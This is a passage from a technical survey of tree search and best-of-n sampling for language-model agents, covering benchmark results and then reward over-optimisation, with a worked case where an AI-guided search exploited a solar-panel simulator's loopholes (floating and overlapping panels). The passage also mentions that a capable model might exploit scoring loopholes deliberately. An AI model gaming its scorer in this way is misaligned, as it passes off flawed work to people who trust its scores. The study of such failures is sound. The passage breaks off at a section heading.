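Zhou and colleagues designed Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) for tasks in which the agent can return to earlier states. They list this requirement and the amount of computation the method needs as its two main limitations.

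LATS selects a node with UCT and has the model propose several actions, usually five. The environment carries out each one, and each resulting node gets the value

V = λ · LM + (1 − λ) · SC

where LM is the model's own grade for the attempt so far, SC measures how often the model proposed the same action, and λ sets their relative weight. The model gives its grade after seeing what the action did, so the grade can take an error message or an empty results page into account. The program then continues from the best new node until the attempt ends, and backs up the result as an average. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and later prompts include it.

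One of the tests was WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products where the agent has to buy an item that matches a written request. Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on 50 requests using GPT-3.5. They compared it with ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which retries the task with written notes on earlier failures. The score is the average percentage of requested features that the purchased item had.

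| Method | Score | Every requirement met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 53.8 | 28 |
| ReAct, best of 30 attempts | 59.1 | 32 |
| Reflexion, 30 attempts | 64.2 | 35 |
| LATS, 30 attempts | 75.9 | 38 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6 |

LATS came much closer than best-of-30 to what the user wanted, but it fully met only three more requests. An attempt in WebShop ends with a purchase, which the simulator then scores, so a search could "buy" up to 30 items for one request. That would be unacceptable in a real shop, where an agent would need a scorer that can evaluate the basket before the agent pays. The WebShop results don't show how well LATS would do with such a scorer.

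HotPotQA, another of the tests, consists of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. On 100 of these questions, ReAct got 32% right with one attempt and 38% with the best of 50 attempts, while LATS got 63% with 50 attempts. LATS proposed five actions at each expansion, so it is fairer to give ReAct 250 attempts, but that raised its score only to 42%. Without the written reflections, LATS still got 58%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the search. However, the environment told the agent whether each submitted answer was correct, which no real user could do, so the 63% is closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would get. A successful search used about 173,000 tokens on average.

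The programming results are closer to ordinary use. Each node was a complete Python function, which the search scored on tests the model had written. The final choice counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, GPT-3.5 solved 56.9% with ReAct, 68.1% with Reflexion and 83.8% with LATS. GPT-4 solved 80.1% without any of these methods, 91.0% with Reflexion and 92.7% with LATS. LATS's lead over Reflexion was 15.7 percentage points with GPT-3.5 but only 1.7 points, or about three problems, with the stronger GPT-4.

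### Searching on web pages

Koh and colleagues used best-first search rather than MCTS. They ran it on WebArena and VisualWebArena, which contain working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The researchers host the copies themselves and can reset them at will.

At each page, the program samples 20 proposals for the next action and keeps the five most common. It carries out each one and queues the resulting pages. A new page takes its parent's score until the program comes back to it, because scoring every page at once would require many more resets. At that point, GPT-4o scores the page from screenshots, giving 1 point if the task is complete, 0.5 if it is on its way to completion and 0 if it is failing. The program averages 20 such scores. After at most 20 nodes, it returns to the best state it has found.

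With GPT-4o as the agent, the search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. The relative gain was largest on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, where success rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. The search looked no more than five actions ahead, which limited how much it could help on longer tasks.

A smaller experiment on 200 tasks included the comparison with independent attempts:

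| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5 |
| Best of about seven complete attempts | 30.0 |
| Search, 5 nodes | 32.0 |
| Search, 20 nodes | 37.0 |
| Search, 20 nodes, one judgement per page | 28.5 |
| Search, 20 nodes, scored by the true outcome | 43.5 |

Complete attempts beyond the seventh hardly helped. The 5-node search used about as much computation as five complete attempts and solved slightly more tasks, about four, than repeated attempts did at their plateau. Improving the scorer helped more than enlarging the tree. Averaging 20 judgements instead of using one added 8.5 points, while going from 5 to 20 nodes added 5.

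A 20-node search needs up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without search, plus the time for resets and replay. Improving how the agent sees and operates the page may be a better use of that effort. AgentOccam-Judge, one of a group of systems that did this, reached 45.7% on WebArena without tree search in the paper's comparison, more than twice the search agent's score. Koh and colleagues point out that one could add search to those systems too, but the gain might be smaller. All of these figures come from 2024 models and are low by current standards.

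### Searching for a software repair

Tree search is easier with code, because a program can restore files exactly and run tests as often as needed. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) introduced an MCTS agent for SWE-bench Lite, the set of real repository bugs on which repeated attempts did so well in *Large Language Monkeys*. Each node is a state of the code and of the agent's work on it, and each step is an action such as searching the files, planning or editing. The software stores the states in a tree of commits, so the agent can return to any earlier version.

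The selection rule is UCT with two extra terms for the depth d of the node:

V + C · √(ln N / n) + α · e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ · √d

The third term favours nodes near the root. With β = 0.5, it falls from α at the first level to 0.14α at the fifth. The last term is a penalty that grows with depth. Together, these two terms spread the early work over several approaches and discourage very long sequences of actions. The program also abandons a branch after several low scores in a row. Antoniades and colleagues based these rules on how engineers try several ideas at first and quickly drop the poor ones.

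A language model scores each node from the whole history of the attempt, including any test results, and writes an explanation of the score. If the search returns to a node's parent, the agent is given that explanation before it proposes another action. For example, if the explanation says that an edit changed the wrong function, the agent can look for the right one. Sharing explanations makes the branches less independent, but it is useful when failures are informative.

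The agent may run the repository's existing tests and write new ones, but it has no access to the tests used to grade its repair. At the end, several copies of a model generate arguments for and against the candidate repairs, and a judge model picks one.

Across five language models, SWE-Search solved 23% more issues than comparable open-source agents without MCTS. This is a relative gain, so an agent that solved 20% of the issues would solve about 25% with search. The agents without MCTS made single attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation that search uses.

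### Searching over whole programs: Google's ERA

In many scientific tasks the product is a program, such as one that forecasts hospital admissions, and another program can score it. The search then has no problem with returning to earlier states, because every node is a complete file that the system can simply load again. Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe, works in this way:

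1. The user supplies a description of the task, the data and code that computes a single quality score. The prompt can also contain a research idea, such as a summary of a published method.
2. The system creates a root program.
3. A selection rule picks one program from anywhere in the tree.
4. The language model receives that program with its score and output, and writes a new version.
5. An isolated environment runs the new version and computes its score.
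6. The new version joins the tree as a child, and the visit counts of all its ancestors rise by 1.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat, typically several hundred times, and the system returns the program with the highest score.

The selection rule is a variant of PUCT. For each program u in the tree, the system calculates

RankScore(u) + c · (1 / |T|) · √N_total / (1 + V(u))

RankScore depends on the program's position when the system sorts all the programs from worst to best. Because it uses ranks, the same value of c can work for tasks with very different scores. The formula replaces the model's prior with 1/|T|, where |T| is the number of programs in the tree, so every program has the same prior. V(u) counts program u and all its descendants, and N_total is the sum of these counts over the whole tree. Aygün and colleagues set c to 1.

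To see how the rule moves the search off a plateau, suppose the rank scores run from 0 to 1. The root has two children, A and B, and A is the best program so far. The model has revised A three times, and each revision scored worse than A. The six programs have visit counts of 6 for the root, 4 for A and 1 for each of the others, so N_total is 14. A gets 1 + 0.12 = 1.12. Its best revision, which ranks second, gets 0.80 + 0.31 = 1.11, so the system revises A again. If this fourth revision is also worse than the best earlier one, A falls to 1.10 and the best revision rises to 1.13. The system then revises that program instead, although A still has the higher rank score.

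The bonus shrinks as the tree grows, so the search becomes greedier over time. A program without children gets a bonus of 0.16 in a tree of 100 programs with an average depth of 9, but 0.07 in a tree of 1,000 with an average depth of 19. Scores stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 nodes.

ERA differs from ordinary MCTS in two ways. It chooses from all programs at once instead of walking down from the root, and its backup updates visit counts but not values, so a good child does not raise its parent's rank. Aygün and colleagues consider the method closer to the Flat UCB algorithm than to any form of MCTS.

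### What ERA achieved

Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 "playground" competitions from 2023 on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. They measured the average percentage of human entrants that each method outranked on the public leaderboards. ERA did substantially better than a single model call and the best of 1,000 calls, and it beat AIDE, an earlier agent that searches over programs. Adding standard expert advice to the prompt improved it further. But the team chose the design and the value of c because they worked best on these competitions, so the result partly reflects tuning, and the scientific tasks are a better test.

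In one of these tasks, a program had to remove technical differences between laboratories from measurements of gene activity in single cells, while preserving the biological differences. To avoid fitting the programs to the benchmark, the team ran the searches on a separate dataset, using 20,000 cells to search and another 20,000 to choose among repeated searches. They then tested the chosen programs on six other datasets with 1.7 million cells in total. A search of 500 nodes took about seven hours.

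The team gave ERA summaries of nine published methods, one per search, and ERA's version beat the published one in eight cases. The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. Its prompt described a method called BBKNN, but at attempt 429 the search introduced a correction step from another method, ComBat. Adding this step by hand also improved the published BBKNN software, which is good evidence that the idea itself was useful. Aygün and colleagues also prompted ERA with combinations of methods and with ideas from other AI systems. In all, 40 of 87 approaches outperformed everything on the public leaderboard.

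The separate data also exposed a weakness. Three of the repeated searches produced programs that could compute only 30, 45 and 57 of the benchmark's 78 measurements. Aygün and colleagues note that nothing in the search selected against running out of memory or time, because it only ever used small datasets. (ERA's exploits in a solar-panel design task, which a later section describes, were less innocent.)

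The COVID-19 study was retrospective. American research teams submit weekly forecasts of hospital admissions, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates an ensemble that combines them. For each period of the 2024–25 season, ERA searched through 2,000 programs and used the preceding six weeks to choose one. The chosen program then forecast weeks that the search had not used. The chosen programs' average error, on a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, was 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble.

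That lead of about 10% comes from a retrospective comparison, not a live contest. ERA used the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025, after any corrections, while the other teams had to use what was available each week. The further claim that 14 ERA strategies beat the ensemble is based on three weeks in April 2025.

Aygün and colleagues also compared ERA with best-of-1000 using five language models. Best-of-1000 had the advantage of more programs, since ERA had only 128 nodes. The table gives the best of three runs for each method on the single-cell task (higher is better) and a flu-forecasting task (lower is better).

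| Model | Cells, best-of-1000 | Cells, ERA | Flu, best-of-1000 | Flu, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.631 | 0.655 | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.613 | 0.633 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.650 | 0.658 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.674 | 0.667 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.664 | 92.4 | 72.7 |

Results typically varied by about 0.01 between runs on the cell task and by about 1 on the flu task. Seven of the ten differences are larger than this variation, and all seven favour ERA, though GPT-5's results varied more than those of the other models. The scores come from validation data, not from a final test.

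This is some of the clearest evidence that a search can beat independent attempts. Both tasks have a fast, graded score, and good programs combine many small improvements that a program written from scratch is unlikely to contain all at once. But best-of-1000 never revises a program, so the comparison shows the value of revision. A simpler procedure that always revised the best program so far might have done as well.

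### Does the search rule matter?

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested that simpler procedure against more elaborate ones. The tests used 22 competitions from MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its result ranks high enough among the human entries. Each agent had 24 hours and one high-end graphics processor.

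The researchers separated an agent into a search policy, which chooses the program to work on next, and operators, the prompts that produce a new program from existing ones. AIDE has separate operators to draft a program, repair a crash, make a single improvement and summarise earlier attempts for the next prompt. Its policy is greedy, so apart from repairs it always improves the program with the highest validation score. The researchers kept these operators and replaced the policy with MCTS or evolutionary search, which maintains a population of programs and can combine two of them.

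With AIDE's operators, the better policies brought only a marginal benefit, according to *ScienceFlow* (2026). Toledo and colleagues concluded that the operators were the bottleneck and wrote better ones. The new operators helped even the greedy agent, and only then could a different policy improve results further. The best combination of policy and operators won medals in 47.7% of attempts, compared with 39.6% for the previous best.

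Even the software around the agent made a large difference. When the team ran AIDE in their own environment, its medal rate was 10.7 points above the published figure, a larger gain than the 8.1 points from the new operators and policies. (The language model may have differed as well.)

Later results also suggest that the rest of the agent matters a great deal. *MARS* (2026), which introduces an agent based on MCTS, lists medal rates for several other agents on MLE-bench. AIDE won medals in 15.6% of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8% with Gemini 3 Pro, so the stronger model helped it very little. Leeroo reached 40.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. However, the two agents ran in different environments, so the gap isn't due only to their designs.

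Toledo and colleagues also measured how much the agents lost by relying on validation scores. An agent can't see the test data, so it submits the program that did best on validation data. Picking the program with the best test score from the same tree would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the policy. Some of that difference is luck, because the highest of many test scores is partly due to chance. Still, the search had often found a better program than the one it submitted. More rounds won't fix this, but a larger validation set might, or a second one that the search uses only for its final choice.

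### Trees for whole research projects

The AI Scientist-v2, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) built at Sakana AI and several universities, uses tree search to produce a complete research paper. The search has four stages. The first looks for a working prototype, the second tunes its settings, the third carries out the main experiments, and the fourth removes components one at a time to see which matter. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from there.

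Within a stage, each node holds an experiment's code, results and plots. If the code crashes, or a model that can read images finds a fault in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy. The system sometimes picks a buggy node to repair and otherwise has a language model choose the most promising of the rest, so the search is best-first. It runs several nodes in parallel. Because each stage builds on a single node, a poor choice at the end of the first stage can affect the whole project. The system repeats the selected experiments with different random starting values, which makes a lucky result easier to spot.

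The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a machine learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, around the top 45% of submissions, and would have been accepted if people had written it. In that paper, the system reported that a proposed training method did not bring significant improvements. This result shows that the whole system can produce a passable workshop paper, but it is little evidence of how much the tree search contributed.

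*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of the tree. The team ran six research agents on 18 machine learning problems, all with GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. Each agent could run 100 experiments per problem, and the team repeated everything three times. The AI Scientist-v2 came first, with an average improvement on unseen test data of 0.193, where 1 is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores. Autoresearch, which has no tree and keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, came second with 0.192. A version of Toledo and colleagues' agent that uses MCTS with UCT came last.

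The agents differed in their prompts and in how they remembered earlier results, so that ranking doesn't prove that UCT is a poor rule. The MCTS agent also made an unusually large share of its progress in the second half of its runs, so it might have gained more from longer runs. But the results do show that an elaborate search doesn't guarantee a good agent. Agents that tried a greater variety of solutions or used more tokens didn't do significantly better either.

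The greedy agent did best on problems where small changes often helped, and got stuck where most changes failed. Zou and colleagues used this finding to build a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts greedily and explores several branches only once progress stalls. It outperformed the other six, but the team designed it after studying how those six behaved, so it still needs a test on new problems. The same plan is easy to try in other agents by starting with a program that keeps only improvements, recording how often a change succeeds, and adding tree search if long stretches pass without an improvement.

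## Why a larger search finds more loopholes

A search returns whatever scores highest. A high score usually means a good solution, but it can also come from a fault in the scoring. A search that tries more solutions has more chances to find such a fault.

### Three ways a bad solution can win

Suppose a search plans delivery routes for five vans. A simulator estimates the total driving time, and the plan with the shortest time wins.

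The simulator may draw the traffic at random, so the same plan takes 410 minutes in one simulation and 385 in the next. Because of this random scorer error, the winner among many plans will often be one that happened to get light traffic.

The task's author may also have left out a constraint because it seemed obvious, such as the rule that vans must return to the depot. A plan that leaves all five vans at their last customers would then obey every written rule, and the simulator would measure its driving time correctly.

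The instructions may also limit each van to 800 kg, but the simulator never adds up the weights. A plan that overloads two vans and leaves the others parked can then score highest.

Scoring a plan several times reveals random error, and averaging the scores reduces it. Neither step helps with loopholes such as the missing return trips and the overloaded vans, because those plans score well every time. Comparing the winning plan with the instructions reveals the overloading, but the missing return trips are harder to catch because someone who knows the business has to notice them.

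Some of a reward model's errors are close to random, but it can also have loopholes. For example, it may consistently give long answers higher scores, so the score partly rewards length even though the instructions are to give a correct answer.

A search can find loopholes without any intention to cheat. If one plan in a thousand leaves out the return trips by accident, its short driving time puts it at the top of the list. A program that shuffled the deliveries at random would eventually return such a plan too. A capable model might exploit a loophole deliberately, which would make such solutions more common, but the search would select them in the same way.

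### A simple model of the risk

Suppose each run finds a valid solution with probability p = 0.02 or a loophole with probability q = 0.001, and otherwise finds nothing usable. Every loophole scores higher than every valid solution, and the program returns the highest-scoring result of n independent runs.

The result is valid if no run finds a loophole and at least one finds a valid solution. The chance that no run finds a loophole is (1 − q)^n. This includes the cases where every run finds nothing, which have probability (1 − p − q)^n, so we subtract them:

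P(valid result) = (1 − q)^n − (1 − p − q)^n

| Runs | Valid result (%) | Loophole (%) | Nothing found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 80.9 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| 151 | 81.9 | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| 500 | 60.6 | 39.4 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

At first, extra runs mostly help in cases where the search would have found nothing. After about 150 runs, few such cases are left, and further runs mostly replace valid solutions with loopholes. For small p and q, the best number of runs is roughly ln((p + q)/q)/p, which gives 152 here (the exact figure is 151). If loopholes were ten times rarer, the peak would rise to 97%, at 263 runs. Closing loopholes therefore helps much more than choosing the best number of runs.

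A small trial can easily miss a rare loophole. If a loophole appears in 1 in 1,000 runs on average, a trial of 100 runs has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case, while a search of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance. By the earlier rule of 3/p, testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

The model assumes that p and q are the same for every task. If a tenth of the tasks had q = 0.01 and the rest had no loophole, the average q would still be 0.001, but 90% of the results would be valid after 1,000 runs instead of 37%. The model also treats all valid solutions as equally good. With a graded score, a longer search may also find better valid solutions, which the table doesn't show.

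The decline depends on loopholes scoring higher. If they score the same as valid solutions and the program picks at random among the best, the formula becomes

P(valid result) = p / (p + q) · (1 − (1 − p − q)^n)

This gives 84% after 100 runs and levels off at 95%. If loopholes score lower than valid solutions, only p matters, and the chance of a valid result approaches 100%.

### Verifiers that pass wrong solutions

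A pass-or-fail verifier gives every passing solution the same score, so it corresponds to the case of equal scores. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that resampling with a verifier is appealing because a program could in principle keep generating solutions until one is correct. But it adds that for code and reasoning, the usual verifiers (unit tests and model judges) also pass some incorrect solutions.

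In the model, a program that stops at the first pass returns a valid solution with probability p/(p + q), however large its budget. With p = 0.02, this is 95%. On a harder problem with p = 0.0005 and the same q, it is 33%, and on a problem the language model can't solve, it is zero. On such a problem, a larger budget makes the program more likely to return a wrong solution when it should report that it found none.

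### How a tree can raise the risk

Tree search doesn't spread its runs evenly. Suppose a tree has 20 possible first steps, and only one of them can lead to the loophole. After that step, 2% of completions use the loophole. If the program spread its runs evenly across the first steps, q would be 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, as before.

Suppose this branch scores slightly better than the others from the start, perhaps because its unfinished plans already leave one van out overnight. If the search runs half its completions there, q rises to 0.01. If valid solutions are equally common in every branch, the chance of a valid result after 100 runs falls from 79% to 32%. The highest chance for any number of runs also falls, from 82% at 151 runs to 39% at 54 runs.

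When each step revises a complete program, the revisions usually keep the loophole. The ten best programs may then be ten versions of the same exploit. A thousand independent runs would produce about 20 valid solutions on average, so a reviewer who rejected the loophole would still have something to use. A tree search that used most of its budget refining the exploit may leave the reviewer with no good alternative.

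Tree search can also have the opposite effect if the branch with the loophole scores badly at first, because the search then visits that branch less often than independent runs would. It is unclear which effect is more common, because the experiments described below test selection among independent samples or reinforcement learning, not tree search.

### When better scores mean worse answers

Testing whether higher scores mean better answers requires knowing the true quality of thousands of answers, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used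 each smaller model to select the highest-scoring of n answers.

As n grew, the true quality of the chosen answers first rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, and a simple curve described it well:

true quality = d · (α − β · d), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here quality is relative to an unselected answer, α and β are constants that depend on the scorer, and d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the language model normally writes. d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality is 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.00 near n = 147, and falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. The decline is gradual because d grows slowly with n.

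Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it for n up to 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than fitting it to all the data afterwards would be. Larger scorers and more training data generally led to better answers, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Random error alone doesn't usually explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. The top-scoring answer is usually worse than its score suggests, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always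 better in the training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They also warn that their formula may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the scorer, an ability they didn't expect the models they tested to have.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point beyond which true quality falls, while the score keeps rising, the hacking threshold. To analyse it, they replace each score with its percentile u, between 0 and 1, among the model's answers. If r(u) is the true quality of answers at percentile u, the average quality of best-of-n is

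∫₀¹ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

The chosen answer's average percentile is n/(n + 1), or about the 91st for n = 10 and the 99.9th for n = 1,000. A large search therefore depends almost entirely on how accurate the scorer is at the very top of its range.

For example, suppose an answer's true quality equals its percentile in the scorer's ranking, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless. The average quality is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.81 for the highest-scored of 10 and 0.36 for the highest-scored of 100. So even with a scorer that ranks 99% of answers perfectly, taking more than about ten samples lowers the average quality.

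Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem under which, as n grows, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They state that any bounded measure of true quality has at most one turning point, but this is too broad. Suppose answers are right only if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n is then right 61% of the time at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 1,000, so there are two turning points. The claim does hold for best-of-n if r(u) has at most one turning point, which is a reasonable assumption for many scorers but worth checking.

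### How training data moves the peak

A scorer trained on more comparisons should withstand a larger search. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit from a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then about σ · √(2 ln m) above average. A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers and gives no information about any others. So however well someone uses the comparisons, the gain can't exceed roughly that of picking the best of 2M answers. A small n sets a similar limit, and the lower of the two applies.

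Taken literally, this means the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, but the gain in quality grows far more slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by 40%.

The experiment repeated Gao's design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M. But a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than the √(ln M) curve when the training labels were noisy. The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. Aouad and colleagues used the true scores to find each peak, which someone running a search usually can't do.

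### Problems with right and wrong answers

For problems with definite answers, best-of-n succeeds if a correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses this by comparing the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong answers. If both distributions are normal, the one with the larger spread eventually produces the highest scores as more answers are sampled, even if its average is lower.

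Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The two highest scores are about equal when

n ≈ exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 · (σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. One reward model, RAMO, gave correct answers to school-level word problems an average of −2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.70, and wrong ones an average of −4.0 with a standard deviation of 1.18. The formula puts the turning point at about 22 samples.

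If the scores of correct answers have a higher average than those of wrong answers and vary at least as much, accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as n grows. If they vary more but have a lower average, accuracy falls at first and recovers only at large n. In both cases, accuracy approaches 100% more slowly than with an exact verifier, because a wrong answer with an unusually high score can always be selected.

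Yano and colleagues tested the theory on recorded answers from *Large Language Monkeys*, which cover 2,878 combinations of problem and model. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score but wrong answers had a larger spread of scores, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall as more answers are sampled. Yet for the four reward models with full tables of results, average accuracy over all problems was still rising at 8,192 samples.

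One reason may be that the turning point often lies beyond 8,192. Another is that the scores weren't normally distributed. In most of the combinations Yano and colleagues summarise, wrong answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Very low scores increase the spread without helping a wrong answer win, so the formula can predict a fall too early.

### Limiting the number of samples

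The simplest remedy is to stop the search before true quality falls. HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, calculates the best n from a sample of answers that have both the scorer's grades and true grades. The true grades might come from a stronger model that would take too much computation to run on every answer. The sample needs to be graded just once, but the chosen n is only as good as the true grades.

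HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). With a high λ, the method nearly always picks the top-scoring answer, and with λ = 0 it ignores the scores. In an artificial test where the scorer was wrong about its top 5% of answers, a tuned λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more samples. In tests with trained scorers, some scorers were so poor that the best setting was λ = 0.

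Yano and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule that needs no true grades. After at least 32 samples, the program fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as representing correct answers. It stops sampling if the other distribution has a larger spread and the estimated turning point has passed. The table shows accuracy in the cases where over-optimisation occurred.

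| Reward model | 32 samples (%) | 8,192 samples (%) | Limit of 8,192 with early stopping (%) | Cost saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 27.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32.0 |

Early stopping prevented only part of the decline. Across all problems, it changed accuracy at the largest budget by less than 0.1 points for the three Skywork models and raised it by 0.7 points for the fourth model. Stopping every problem at 32 samples would have protected the cases in the table, but it would have lowered overall accuracy with the largest Skywork model by six points. Early stopping therefore mainly saves computation.

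### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another remedy keeps n large but lowers the scores of unusual answers, on the grounds that a scorer is least reliable there. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so the program subtracts its error from the score:

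adjusted score = score − λ · prediction error

This λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but also used it on competition mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

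| Problems | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

At 512 samples the penalty helped on all three sets, by 9.6 points on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues say accuracy there improves steadily with n, but their figures show a small drop, from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1%. On the other two sets, the reward model with the penalty did worse at 512 samples than the reward model alone at its best n. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked better than either, which suggests that the reward model was a poor guide to these problems.

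A majority vote also favours typical answers, but the main results don't include one, so it isn't clear how much the trained network adds. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the penalty rejected a wrong answer that had also ignored the required format.

The penalty takes two extra passes through neural networks per answer, about as much computation as scoring the answer again. The passes can run in parallel with the scoring. Training the network requires typical prompts and sampled answers but no human labels. The program also needs access to the reward model's internal representations.

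More seriously, the penalty lowers the scores of good answers that are unusual. This matters little for school mathematics, but a new proof or a better scientific program may be exactly such an answer. The penalty also misses loopholes that look ordinary. If many typical plans leave the vans at their last customers, those plans won't be unusual, so they will keep their high scores.

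## Finding and closing loopholes in a search

To close a loophole, somebody has to find out how the winning solution got its score and then change the scorer, because stopping the search early or penalising unusual answers leaves the loophole in place. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes repeatedly closing loopholes this way while using ERA, Google's search over scientific programs, to design solar panels.

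### Solar panels that floated

A flat solar panel makes poor use of the morning and evening sun. At 7 a.m. on the longest day of the year in Boston, it receives only about a third of the direct sunlight that it would if it faced the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues showed that panels arranged in three dimensions can collect much more energy from the same area of roof. One of their designs is an open cube, with panels on the floor and all four walls. Brenner and colleagues asked ERA for a better design.

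Each node of the search was a program that produced a list of triangular panels, given by the coordinates of their corners. The scorer was a simulator that modelled the sun's path across the Boston sky on 21 June in six-minute steps. At each step, it divided every panel into small cells and traced a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the line hit another panel, the cell was in shade. The simulator then added up the day's energy, including light that one panel reflected onto another.

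The two written limits were that every corner had to lie inside a box standing on the roof and that the total panel area couldn't exceed a set multiple of the area of the base. Nothing required the panels to be attached to anything.

The first search found designs that scored about four times as much as a flat panel. In the one the paper shows, panels float in mid-air and sunlight passes underneath them. Antigravity, the Google coding agent that examined the results with a human expert, spotted the problem and proposed a check. The check starts from the triangles that touch the ground, moves on to every triangle that shares a corner with one of those, and continues until it finds no more. If it hasn't reached every triangle, the design gets a heavy penalty.

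The next search also produced suspiciously high scores, this time from stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. Because the simulator has limited numerical precision, the upper of two panels cast no shadow when the gap between them was this small, so several panels could collect the same sunlight. The paper's conclusion lists "overlap penalties" among the repairs but doesn't explain how they work. It also mentions designs that avoided shade by extending outside the box, which stricter coordinate checks prevented.

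A rough calculation would have shown earlier that something was wrong. However the panels are arranged, they can't collect more sunlight than enters the box. By the study's own formula for the strength of the sun, the direct light that enters a cube during that day is about 2.6 times what a flat panel on its base absorbs. The paper's text describes a box half as high as it is wide, but only a cube has room for the open-cube design, and a lower box would receive even less light. A score four times that of a flat panel is therefore impossible inside the box, even with every panel properly supported, so the first winners probably had more than one fault.

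### What the search found after the repairs

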